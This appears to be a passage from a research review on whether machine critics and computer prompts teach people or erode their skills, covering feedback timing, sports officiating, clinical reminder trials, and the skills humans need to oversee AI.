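The simplest critique is a verdict of right or wrong. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente (2026) in which 289 medical students worked on simulated diagnoses. Some had an AI's advice, some also saw how confident the AI was, and others had its advice and learned after each case whether they and the AI had been right. All the students later diagnosed 70 cases alone. In 30 of these, the correct answer depended on a hidden rule that they could have learned only from experience.

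| Unaided cases | Advice | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule (30 cases) | 48% correct | 46% | 56% |
| Known rules (40 cases) | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All 70 cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Cabitza and Vicente concluded that feedback had helped students learn the hidden rule. But according to the reanalysis, the correct answer to every hidden-rule case was "positive". A student who had learned nothing about the rule but had become more inclined to answer "positive" would also have scored higher on these cases. The lower score on the known rules fits this explanation, because answering "positive" more often would produce more false alarms. The researchers also assigned students to groups by month of birth, which is probably close to random but not truly random.

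The experiment therefore doesn't show whether feedback taught the students to recognise a disease or to suspect it more often. A critic that regularly points out abnormalities radiologists missed, but seldom comments on their false alarms, may teach them to report more abnormalities without making them better at telling which ones are real. A fair test would include similar numbers of positive and negative cases and count both missed abnormalities and false alarms.

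### Why frequent comments can hold people back

In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback and people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but in more than a third of the comparisons it made performance worse. Whether the feedback was positive or negative did not explain why the results differed.

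Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it shifts attention from the task to the self. Telling a student that they missed an antibody keeps them thinking about antibodies, while telling them that they are below average may leave them thinking about their ability. Most critics have an advantage here because they comment on the work. But their review was mainly about performance rather than later unaided skill.

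Research on learning physical movements suggests another way feedback can do harm. According to the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984, feedback steers people to the right response during practice, and they come to depend on it. People who are always told immediately how far off they were have little need to judge this for themselves. They then do badly when the feedback stops, because they never learned to detect their own errors.

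In *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning*, Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had people practise moving a lever in a particular pattern. One group received feedback on their errors after every attempt. The other received it after half of their attempts, more often early in practice than later. The groups performed about equally well during practice, but the group that had received less feedback was more accurate on a test without feedback the next day.

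Moving a lever is very different from diagnosing a patient, but a similar result has appeared in computer programming. In *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback* (1990), Schooler and Anderson taught people the programming language LISP with either immediate or delayed feedback on their errors. In one experiment, the immediate-feedback group finished the practice problems 18% faster than the delayed-feedback group, but was slower on the test and made twice as many errors. Schooler and Anderson thought delayed feedback had given people practice at finding and correcting errors. Another of their experiments did not find this harm, so the effect seems to depend on the conditions.

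These results add to the concern that people will lose the habit of checking their own work if a critic comments on every slip as it happens.

### When immediate help works better

Strong evidence also favours immediate comments. VanLehn (2011), in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, reviewed experiments on programs that teach subjects such as physics and algebra. Programs that respond to each step of a student's solution raised test scores by 0.76 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, almost as much as human tutors did. Programs that respond only to the final answer raised them by 0.31. In an experiment with a programming tutor, Corbett and Anderson (2001) found that students with immediate feedback finished the exercises fastest and did about as well on later tests as students who chose when to get feedback.

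These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider what a learner would do without the comment. A beginner who makes a mistake in the second line of a long physics problem may spend 20 minutes on equations that can't work, and may never discover why. An immediate comment saves that time for useful practice. Someone who knows the subject better would probably notice the odd result and trace it back to the second line, so the comment removes a chance to practise checking.

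The type of feedback also matters. In the lever experiment, the feedback was how far off each movement was, so people could adjust the next one without much thought. A good tutoring program gives a reason or a hint and leaves the student to do the next step. That takes more thought, and the student can reuse the reason in another problem.

*Fostering the Intelligent Novice* (Mathan and Koedinger, 2005) compared two versions of a tutor for writing spreadsheet formulas. The first stepped in as soon as a formula was wrong. The second let people make reasonable mistakes and see the odd results in the spreadsheet, and helped only if they tried to move on without fixing them. People who used the second version did better on later tests. The difference in timing was small, but it gave people time to look for the error themselves while the problem was still fresh.

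Immediate comments seem best for people who could not find the error alone, and for errors that would waste the rest of the exercise. A short delay seems better once people have a reasonable chance of catching the error on their own. This is an inference from studies of different tasks and learners. To test it directly, researchers would have to vary the delay and the learner's skill in the same experiment, and measure retention.

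### Designing a critic that teaches

A critic that is meant to teach should give the reason for each objection, in terms of what the person did. Warning that people passing through the door could knock a pan off the stove helps with the next kitchen too, whereas saying only that the plan is unacceptable, or that the stove should move half a metre, helps with the current plan alone. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports this, as does the mathematics trial described earlier, in which people learned more from explanations than from answers alone.

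The critic should also hold back the full solution at first. It could start by saying which part of the proposal has a problem, explain the problem if the person can't find it, and show a correct version only if the explanation doesn't help. The first message has to be specific enough to act on, because few students revised their work after purely reflective comments. Combining a clear objection with a question is a sensible way to start, though the evidence for it is about revision rather than learning.

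The direct evidence for withholding solutions is weaker than it first appeared. The school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues compared hints with answers, but it assigned 44 whole classes rather than individual pupils. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the results with methods suited to so few classes, the advantage of hints on the unaided exam was 5 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from 2 points worse to 12 points better. It also became uncertain whether pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot did worse than those who had used no AI. The trial does not prove that holding back the answer works, but doing so is still reasonable because people need practice at finding it.

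Asking people to check their own work before they see the comments might preserve some of the skill that frequent feedback erodes. *How Adding Metacognitive Requirements in Support of AI Feedback in Practice Exams* (2025) describes a practice exam system for a large biology course that required students to explain each answer and state how confident they were. In surveys and interviews, students said they carried these habits into their real exams. This evidence is mostly self-reported, and self-reports were a poor guide to learning in the transfusion experiment. A better measure would be whether, over time, people find more errors in their own proposals before the critic comments.

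Finally, a critic should comment less often as the person improves. It could comment immediately on a type of error that is new to the person, wait until the end of the case once they have avoided that error several times, and later check only occasional cases. If the error came back, the critic would resume commenting. It would have to track each type of error separately, because a technologist may have mastered the Rule of Three and still misjudge weak antibodies.

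In a hospital, the critic also has to prevent mistakes from reaching patients, so a laboratory can't reduce its comments if that would let a trainee issue the wrong blood. But the critic could stay silent while the technologist works and comment only when they submit an answer, before anyone acts on it. The technologist would have to check their own work, and the patient would still be protected. The laboratory could also train people on old cases with known answers, with the critic turned off, because mistakes on those cases do no harm.

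## Effort while the critic is on and performance once it is off

People who expect a critic to catch their mistakes may put less work into their proposals. In a laboratory experiment, people searched images less thoroughly when they knew software would mark suspicious areas afterwards. But tennis and baseball officials, whose mistakes are corrected in front of a whole stadium, did not become less accurate overall. When researchers or clinics removed prompts that had improved doctors' decisions, much of the improvement usually disappeared. More of it lasted in a few cases, and the cause of the original mistakes seems to explain part of the difference.

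### Why a check could lower or raise effort

Suppose an employee is deciding whether to reread a report before sending it to a client, and each error that reaches the client does her 100 units of harm (the numbers here are invented). Without a critic, each error she finds by rereading prevents 100 units of harm. Now suppose a critic catches 80% of errors before the report goes out, and only she sees its comments. The critic would catch most of the errors she could find herself, so finding one prevents 20 units of harm on average. Rereading takes as long as before but has a fifth of the benefit.

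If her colleagues see the corrections, and the embarrassment of each one counts as a loss of 150, then finding an error herself spares her an average loss of 140, made up of 20 for the errors the critic would miss and 120 for the corrections she avoids. She therefore has more reason to reread than she had without a critic. In this simple model, a critic increases effort when being corrected is worse for a person than leaving the error uncorrected, and reduces it when being corrected is less bad.

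Most critics comment in private, which Irandoust thought was one reason people don't take their criticism badly. The same privacy means people lose little by making a careless proposal. People also take care for other reasons, such as pride in their work, so we can't use the model to predict how much they will slacken.

### Searching before the software does

In some breast screening, a radiologist searches the X-ray alone and then again with software that marks suspicious areas. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked whether expecting a second search makes the first one less thorough. They had 52 people without medical training search 100 synthetic images for clusters of small specks, like the calcium deposits that can indicate cancer. Everyone did the task both with and without the software, and the researchers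 tracked the eye movements of 48 of them.

People searched less of the image before the marks appeared than they did without the software. They then found more of the targets the software marked. There was no significant difference for targets the software missed, where a careless first search should do the most harm. The second search may have made up for the weaker first one.

This experiment is one of the few direct tests of effort in a human-first arrangement, and it supports the worry about slackening. But the participants may have relied on the second look rather than on the software, because someone who knows they will see an image twice can sensibly spread the search over both views, even without a machine. The participants also had no professional training and no patients at risk. Testing this in real screening is harder because, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to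 find low prevalence cancers* points out, researchers can't know how many cancers a radiologist missed unless those cancers show up later.

### Officials who are corrected in public

Professional tennis gives a much larger test, with experts and real consequences. Line judges call balls in or out, and since 2006 players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call. The Hawk-Eye camera system then shows on a large screen where the ball landed. The judge always decides first, but unlike a critic, Hawk-Eye makes a binding ruling, and only when a player asks.

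Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, could measure the judges' own accuracy because Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls. They compared 109 matches without challenges with 589 that had them. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, judges got about 14% of calls wrong before the change. The error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. If the judges had been relying on Hawk-Eye to catch their mistakes, their first calls should have become less accurate.

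The kinds of mistakes did change. Judges wrongly called balls in 8.6 percentage points more often when they landed less than 20 mm outside the line, and wrongly called balls out 4.1 points less often when they landed just inside it. Almog and colleagues think judges wanted to avoid having an "out" call overturned, which is more awkward than having an "in" call overturned. A mistaken "out" stops the rally, so after a reversal the chair umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and the players may argue about that decision. On serves landing within 20 mm of the line, where judges already got about 32% of calls wrong, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

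Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and when Almog and colleagues looked only at events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift towards "in" was smaller and could have been due to chance. Still, the tennis records contain little sign of people taking less care overall. They also show that counting errors is not enough, because a critic that makes one type of mistake more embarrassing than another can push people towards the less embarrassing one without making them better at the task.

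Baseball adopted a similar arrangement in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it crossed an area called the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Players can now challenge that call, and a camera system gives the final ruling. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed more than four million calls from 2015 to 2026. They separated where an umpire draws the edge of the zone from how consistently the umpire applies it. An umpire who paid less attention should become less consistent on pitches near the edge.

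In 2026, the strike zones umpires called moved closer to the machine's, but their consistency followed the trend of earlier years. As in tennis, there is no sign that umpires tried less hard. The league also introduced a new definition of the strike zone that season, which could explain the shift.

The three studies fit the model of public and private correction. Effort fell among people whose corrections nobody else saw, while officials corrected in front of a crowd maintained their accuracy. But the image searchers were amateurs in a laboratory and the officials were professionals whose careers depended on their calls, so publicity is only one of several possible reasons for the difference. None of the studies followed people using a private critic at work for months, the situation most relevant to workplace critics.

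### Help at will in chess training

People can also save effort by asking for help before they have thought hard. Poulidis and colleagues studied this in a 12-week experiment with more than 200 chess-club students. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the training platform, all the students received the same automatic tips, and one group could also ask the AI at any time for help that revealed the solution.

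The students who could ask for help played better during training games. INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, reports that they then played substantially worse than the others in tests without AI. PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* reports that students with help on demand improved by about 30% over the training period, and those without it by 64%.

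Accounts of the experiment's design disagree on whether both groups had the same overall amount of help. PYMNTS reports that they did, and that they differed only in when they could get it. According to the platform's own description, one group received everything the other did, plus solutions on request. If that description is right, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the students who could request solutions had more help, including help that replaced their own search for a move.

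Help on demand seems to have slowed learning rather than stopped it. Glessmer (2026) notes that students in both groups improved more than students who had no access to the platform. That comparison includes the benefit of extra practice, so it is weak evidence of the AI's effect.

When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the students who had the button picked no tips at all, the most popular answer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one student told the researchers, "I want to think for myself, not use the button." These students apparently found it hard to resist help they would rather not have had, so telling people to try first may not be enough.

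An older experiment also found that learners do not always use their freedom well. In *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame*, novices studied chess exercises and chose moves to study again. Those required to choose at least two moves per exercise did better during the learning phase than those who could choose any number.

Giving feedback only after the player has moved removes the temptation to take the machine's answer instead of working one out. The temptation returns if the critic has a button that shows the machine's answer, as the Transfusion Medicine Tutor does.

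### McDonald's reminders

Effort during use matters for expertise mainly if it changes what people can do afterwards. *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (McDonald, 1976) describes one of the earliest tests of withdrawing a computer aid, in an outpatient clinic. McDonald wrote 390 rules that searched patients' records for situations a physician should act on. For example, the computer printed a reminder to check potassium if a patient was taking a diuretic, a drug that makes the body lose water, because some diuretics can also lower potassium to dangerous levels.

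These reminders resemble critics only loosely. They responded partly to the physician's earlier decisions, such as prescribing the diuretic. But they came on paper with the patient's forms, before the physician had decided what to do at that visit, so they were a machine-first aid for that decision.

Nine physicians each worked both with and without reminders, some starting with them and others without. Each period lasted about two months, according to Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*. The physicians responded to 51% of 327 events when they had reminders and to 22% of 385 events when they did not.

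The order of the two conditions makes it possible to test whether the reminders had a lasting effect. One group of physicians worked unaided after two months of reminders, and the other worked unaided before seeing any. The first group should have done better unaided than the second if the reminders had taught physicians what to look for, and worse if physicians had come to depend on them. McDonald found that order made no significant difference, which suggests that the reminders had neither effect. He concluded that many of the errors probably came from human limits in processing information rather than from faults that could be corrected.

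This null result is weak. The two groups had only four and five physicians. If physicians' personal response rates varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which would not be unusual, the groups' unaided rates would have had to differ by about 16 points to reach statistical significance. The reminders raised the response rate by 29 points, so half of that gain could easily have lasted undetected. The study could also have missed dependence of a similar size, or a mixture in which some physicians learned and others started to rely on the computer.

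The physicians also had little chance to learn particular rules. Each saw about 36 events with reminders, spread over 390 rules. Some rules must have come up repeatedly, but each physician would have seen most of them once or not at all. The reminders could still have made physicians more watchful in general, but there is no sign that they did.

### Why the physicians had not acted

Later studies by the same group give better evidence about why physicians missed these events. McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980), in *Physician response to computer reminders*, tested reminders with 31 doctors in training and nurse practitioners. The average clinician responded to 38.4% of events with reminders and 19.8% without. The researchers also cited medical articles in some reminders and kept copies in the clinic, expecting that clinicians who disagreed with the computer would want to read the evidence.

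The references had no effect on what clinicians did, and nobody borrowed any of the articles. They may have already known what was in the reminders, but busy clinicians might ignore a reference whether or not they know the subject. Because they didn't read the articles, the result also can't show whether the articles would have taught them anything.

Other clinicians chose not to act because they thought the computer was wrong, and they wrote strong replies on the printed reports. For instance, the program recommended a yearly potassium test for every patient taking certain diuretics, while some physicians would test only patients who had symptoms or who also took the heart drug digitalis. McDonald and his co-authors considered this view defensible, so some of the "errors" in these studies were differences of opinion.

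The most useful evidence comes from a two-year trial. McDonald, Hui and colleagues (1984), in *Reminders to Physicians from an Introspective Computer Medical Record*, randomly assigned 61 residents to receive reminders and 54 to work without them. Residents with reminders responded to 49% of the events, compared with 29% for the others. Residents also said what they intended to do in each kind of situation. These intentions accounted for about a third of the variation in the actions of residents who received reminders, but did not predict what the other residents did.

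If residents had failed to order a test because they disagreed with it or had never heard of it, their intentions should have predicted their actions in both groups. Forgetting would keep them from acting on their intentions unless they were reminded. This argument isn't conclusive, since a significant result in one group and none in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. But it is evidence about the cause of the errors that doesn't depend on what happened after the reminders stopped.

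### An antibiotic critic that the hospital did not replace

A system in the Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics of Maryland was much closer to a critic, because it responded to the doctor's own order. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for acute bronchitis and other chest and sinus infections that don't need them. When a doctor tried to prescribe azithromycin or gatifloxacin, the program prompted the doctor for the diagnosis and compared the order with published guidelines. If the patient didn't need an antibiotic, it withheld the order form and suggested ways to keep the patient satisfied without one. The doctor could override it by giving a reason.

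After about three and a half years, gatifloxacin left the market because of side effects and was replaced by moxifloxacin, another fluoroquinolone. Gifford, Vaeth and colleagues (2017), in *Decision support during electronic prescription to stem antibiotic overuse*, describe how the hospital left moxifloxacin without a critic to test whether doctors had absorbed the guidelines they had seen every time they tried to order gatifloxacin. The table shows how many of the visits that ended in a prescription followed the guidelines.

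| Antibiotic | Critic | January 2004 to May 2006 | May 2006 to December 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoroquinolones | On, then off | 39 of 44 (89%) | 59 of 115 (51%) |
| Azithromycin | On throughout | 49 of 69 (71%) | 32 of 61 (52%) |
| All other antibiotics | Never on | 44 of 268 (16%) | 62 of 478 (13%) |

After three and a half years of correction, prescribers evidently still needed the critic. Without it, nearly half of the fluoroquinolone prescriptions were unnecessary. Use of these drugs rose in Maryland until it matched the rest of the national Veterans Affairs system, where it had been falling.

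The drop may exaggerate the effect of removing the critic, because something else may also have been making prescribing worse. Azithromycin prescriptions became less appropriate too, by 19 points, although their critic was still running. Gifford and colleagues report this change as not significant, but a simple chi-square test on their counts suggests that chance would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time.

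The study has no figures for fluoroquinolones from before the critic, so it does not show whether the remaining 51% is a partial success, even though that is far above the 13% for other antibiotics. Doctors may always have kept these drugs for more serious illnesses such as pneumonia, for which the guidelines recommend antibiotics.

The bottom row of the table is the most discouraging evidence on whether critics teach. The guidelines advise against any antibiotic for ordinary bronchitis. Yet while the critic applied this rule to two drugs, only 16% of prescriptions for other antibiotics followed it. Some doctors may have switched to an uncovered drug to get round the critic, but either way, the lesson did not transfer to the other antibiotics.

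### Prompts, comparisons and audits that stopped

A randomised trial supports the same conclusion. Meeker, Linder and Fox (2016), in *Effect of behavioral interventions on inappropriate antibiotic prescribing among primary care practices*, tested three ways of discouraging unnecessary antibiotics. The first suggested other treatments through the record system. The second prompted doctors to write a justification when they prescribed an antibiotic for a condition that didn't call for one. Like a critic, this prompt responded to the doctor's own choice. The third sent doctors a monthly email comparing them with the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics, and did not intervene at the moment of prescribing.

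The 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians in 47 practices. Justifications and peer comparison both reduced unnecessary prescribing more than education alone did. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* describes how Linder and colleagues followed the clinicians for a year after the interventions ended. The table shows the share of visits that ended in an unnecessary prescription.

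| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The group that received the justification prompt began the year 8.1 points below the control group and ended it 1.6 points below, which was no longer a significant difference. The peer comparison group was still 5.5 points below the controls. Some practices received more than one intervention, so the raw figures overlap, but peer comparison was also the only intervention with a lasting effect after the researchers adjusted for this.

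The researchers suggest that doctors quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared from their screens, whereas nothing on the screen changed when the emails stopped. They also think peer comparison may have led doctors to see careful prescribing as part of who they are. The trial didn't test either explanation, and its participants were volunteers.

The loss of these gains has little to do with the critic being a machine. In a trial by Gerber and colleagues, people audited the prescriptions of nine children's practices and gave the doctors feedback, while nine other practices received nothing. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Optimal Antibiotic Use Wanes Without Clinician Feedback* reports that broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and should be used sparingly, fell from 26.8% to 14.3% of prescriptions in the audited practices and from 28.4% to 22.6% in the control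 practices. Eighteen months after the audits ended, the share had risen to 27.9% in the audited practices and 30.2% in the control practices, even though the audited doctors had received education as well as feedback.

This contrasts with the trial by Meeker and colleagues, in which peer comparison had a lasting effect even though, like an audit, it tells doctors how they are doing. Later evidence falls between the two. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covered 260,900 visits to 29 practices that had received an educational session and peer comparison. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped. About half of the reduction remained, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the reduction could reflect a general decline in prescribing.

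### Two improvements that lasted

A Danish trial had the opposite result from the antibiotic prompts. General practices there test some patients' blood on their own equipment. To check its accuracy, they should send a sample to a central laboratory once a month for each type of test and compare the results, but many didn't. In *The effectiveness of computer reminders for improving quality assessment for point-of-care testing*, Kousgaard, Siersma and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 286 practices to receive reminders in one of two four-month periods. A practice received a message only if it had sent no samples the month before, so the reminders responded to something it had failed to do, much as a critic's comments do.

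The table shows the average number of checks per practice in each four-month period, out of a possible eight.

| Practices | Before | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders in the first period | 1.22 | 3.76 | 3.41 | 3.18 |
| Reminders in the second period | 1.11 | 2.35 | 3.81 | 2.83 |

Practices that had reminders in the first period were still doing 3.18 checks in the third, four to eight months after the reminders stopped. Part of this was due to a general campaign that encouraged the checks throughout. With the campaign alone, the other practices reached 2.35 in the first period. Against that benchmark, the early group kept about 60% of the advantage the reminders had given it. This estimate is rough because it compares different periods and the campaign's effect may have grown, but the early group does not seem to have returned to its old habits.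 Checks fell more after the reminders stopped in the practices that had them in a later period.

Drivers also seem to have kept what a warning device taught them. Ben-Yaacov, Maltz and Shinar (2002), in *Effects of an in-vehicle collision avoidance warning system*, studied a device that warned drivers of imminent collisions but sometimes made mistakes. Drivers tended to overestimate the distance to the car in front and so followed too closely. After a fairly short time with the device, they kept longer, safer distances for at least six months. Ben-Yaacov and colleagues recommended considering such devices for driver training.

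### Lapses, gaps in knowledge and pressure

One explanation for these results is that a prompt can correct two different problems. The first is that someone doesn't know a rule or has a mistaken belief. A critic can fix that with a good explanation or enough examples, and the person then no longer needs the critic. The second is that someone knows the rule but forgets to apply it when busy. A prompt corrects that lapse, but the person will be just as busy after the prompt is removed, so the lapses return.

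McDonald's reminders fit this well. The 1984 trial gives separate evidence that many of the missed actions were lapses, and the 1976 study found no sign of a lasting gain, though it was too small to rule one out. The drivers also fit, because misjudging distances is closer to a mistaken belief than to forgetting, and the correction lasted. So do the students who used the Transfusion Medicine Tutor, who had never properly learned the procedure and could still carry it out directly after training.

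The antibiotic studies don't fit either half of the explanation. Prescribing an antibiotic is a deliberate step, so forgetting is an unlikely cause. And if the doctors hadn't known the guidelines, years of seeing them should have solved the problem. Another possible cause, which Gifford and colleagues mention, is pressure to satisfy patients who seem to expect a prescription. A doctor can know that bronchitis doesn't need an antibiotic and still find it easier to prescribe one than to argue.

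While a prompt is running, prescribing takes more effort because the doctor has to write a justification, and refusal may be easier because the doctor can tell the patient that the computer advises against the drug. When the prompt is removed, the patient's expectations remain. An explanation of the error therefore has to include the doctor's motives as well as knowledge and attention. Motives would also explain why the effect of peer comparison outlasted that of the prompts in one trial, if peer comparison changed what doctors wanted to do. They don't explain why the gains from Gerber's audits vanished completely.

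The Danish practices are a poor fit for a different reason. Forgetting a monthly check looks like a typical lapse, yet much of the improvement lasted. A practice can permanently fix this kind of forgetting by putting the check in the calendar or making it a nurse's job, which a physician can't do for 390 different rules. The reminders may have led practices to set up such a routine without improving anyone's memory, but this is a guess, because Kousgaard and colleagues had no data on what the practices changed.

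Evidence from baseball umpires is also hard to square with the explanation. An umpire whose call is overturned learns that the edge of the strike zone is not where they placed it, so the correction addresses a gap in knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that after the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game, but the adjustment was no longer detectable by the start of the next game. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. Umpires also had only two or three calls overturned per game, spread over the four edges of the zone, and each correction covered a single pitch. People may need many such corrections, or need to be told why they were wrong, before the change lasts.

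| Study | Likely cause of the errors | After the help stopped | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald, reminders | Mostly lapses | No detectable lasting gain | Yes, but the test was weak |
| Ben-Yaacov and colleagues, distance warnings | Misjudged distance | Gain lasted at least six months | Yes |
| Gifford and colleagues, antibiotic critic | Probably pressure from patients | Much of the gain lost | Only with motives added |
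| Meeker and colleagues, justification prompt | Probably pressure from patients | Most of the gain lost | Only with motives added |
| Kousgaard and colleagues, equipment checks | Probably lapses | Much of the gain lasted | Only if practices set up a routine |
| Lee and colleagues, overturned calls | Misplaced edge of the zone | No detectable effect by the next game | Poorly |

An explanation like this is easy to fit to the results by deciding afterwards which errors were lapses. Only the driver study and the 1984 trial provide evidence about the cause that is separate from the result. The causes the table gives for the other cases are plausible interpretations. The distinction between lapses and gaps in knowledge is still useful to someone installing a critic, who can first ask people to solve a few cases without time pressure. Errors that people still make are more likely to come from gaps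 in knowledge, which a critic has some chance of correcting.

### Losing the gain without becoming dependent

In most of these studies, people lost some or all of what they had gained from the prompts but did not end up worse than comparable people who had never had them. Eighteen months after Gerber's audits ended, the audited doctors were prescribing slightly fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics than the controls. All three groups in the follow-up by Linder and colleagues were still below the control group. These results do not meet the definition of dependence used here.

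*Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback* describes an exception, a trial by Chambers in which physicians who received reminders for only half of their patients did worst. They may have taken the absence of a reminder to mean that there was nothing to do.

Having the tool only some of the time is also one possible reason the Polish colonoscopy doctors' performance declined, although the Japanese doctors worked that way for three years without a decline.

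## Whether proposing keeps the skills that human oversight needs

Proposing gives people practice at doing a task, which is one of the skills that oversight needs. It gives them much less practice at judging work, especially work they did not produce. In one laboratory experiment, people who had controlled a system by hand were later better at noticing its faults, but there is little similar evidence from jobs such as programming or diagnosis. A very good machine critic may also make employers less willing to pay for this practice.

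### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument that overseers need practice comes from the automation of factories and power stations. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, but an operator who has only watched for years may have lost even the skills needed for routine operation.

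Bainbridge wrote that when an experienced operator in a process plant changes a setting, the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas an inexperienced operator overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who is out of practice may also overshoot, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections.

Knowledge has the same problem. People recall it less easily if they seldom use it, and they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. In Bainbridge's day, former manual operators ran the automated plants. She reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training people.

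Watching is difficult too, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them log the readings doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since it is unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it.

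### Anthropic's engineers

Programmers who work with AI have begun to describe a similar problem. For *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work and had to supervise the rest. One estimated that at least 70% of their job was now reviewing and revising code rather than writing it.

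Some engineers worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may weaken if people use it too much. One engineer was less concerned about losing the ability to write code than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. To maintain their skills, some engineers occasionally do a task by hand that they know Claude could do.

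Others were unconcerned. One agreed their skills were fading but thought they could get them back if needed. Another said people who worry about getting rusty assume that programming will one day go back to how it was. Some compared the change to the arrival of programming languages that manage a computer's memory automatically, so that most programmers no longer needed to know how. One of them added that most engineers had lost a deep understanding of memory as a result.

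These are opinions, and nobody tested whether the engineers had become worse at reviewing code. The responses were not anonymous, and people with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The survey dates from August 2025, and AI models have since become much more capable. The survey does show that people who supervise AI every day take Bainbridge's argument seriously, though many of them disagree with it.

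### The argument for critics, premise by premise

When people make proposals first and machines critique them, people still do the work, which seems to preserve their skills. This arrangement should keep people able to oversee machines if three premises are true: oversight needs skill in the task, skill needs practice, and making proposals provides that practice.

A person who has to take over a task clearly needs skill in it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call domain knowledge a prerequisite for intervening when automation fails. But some oversight may require different skills. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give the example of a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist checks individual diagnoses, while safety officers watch for a gradual decline in the program's accuracy.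 A safety officer needs to understand error rates but may not need to read a scan. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise notes that organisations can train people to detect AI failures without making them experts in the task.

This supports the view that oversight will need new skills in place of old ones. However, the new skills may depend partly on the old. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) found that both predict how well people program by telling an AI what they want. This correlation doesn't prove that studying computer science makes people better at directing an AI, since able people may do well at both. Expertise also doesn't guarantee good supervision. Mitchell and her co-authors point out that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses it to write in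 an unfamiliar programming language.

The second premise, that skill needs practice, is well supported, because people lose skills they don't use for months. But it leaves open how much practice is enough. Airline pilots who almost never practised without automation could still fly by hand fairly well, so an overseer may not need to propose a solution for every case.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Fan divides the thinking in a task into planning, generating, monitoring, verifying and correcting. When people work with a critic, they plan and generate their own proposals, but the critic does much of the verifying. Overseers mostly verify and correct. Proposing therefore preserves the skills that oversight needs only if skill at producing work carries over to judging it.

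### Does skill at producing work carry over to judging it?

The most direct test comes from *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982). Eighteen people tried to keep a cursor on a moving target, or watched an autopilot do so. Occasionally, the computer changed how the cursor responded to the controls, and they had to pull a trigger when they noticed.

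An earlier report by Kessel and Wickens, *The Internal Model*, gives the details. One group controlled the cursor for three days and then watched the autopilot for three days. Another did the reverse, and a third only watched. People noticed the changes faster and more accurately when they were in control. The group that controlled first was also better at watching than people who started by watching. Three days of watching did not make the third group reliably better at it.

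This finding supports the argument for proposing, because the people who had done the task became better judges of how someone else was doing it. But each group had only six people, and much of the advantage may have come from feeling the change through the hand control, which has no counterpart in checking a diagnosis. Researchers also disagree about whether people notice faults better while they are controlling. *Lessons Lost*, a review from the research organisation MITRE, describes work by Ephrath and Curry in which people seemed to detect failures better under automatic control. That work compared people while they were controlling or watching, so it doesn't contradict the finding that skill gained from controlling carried over to watching.

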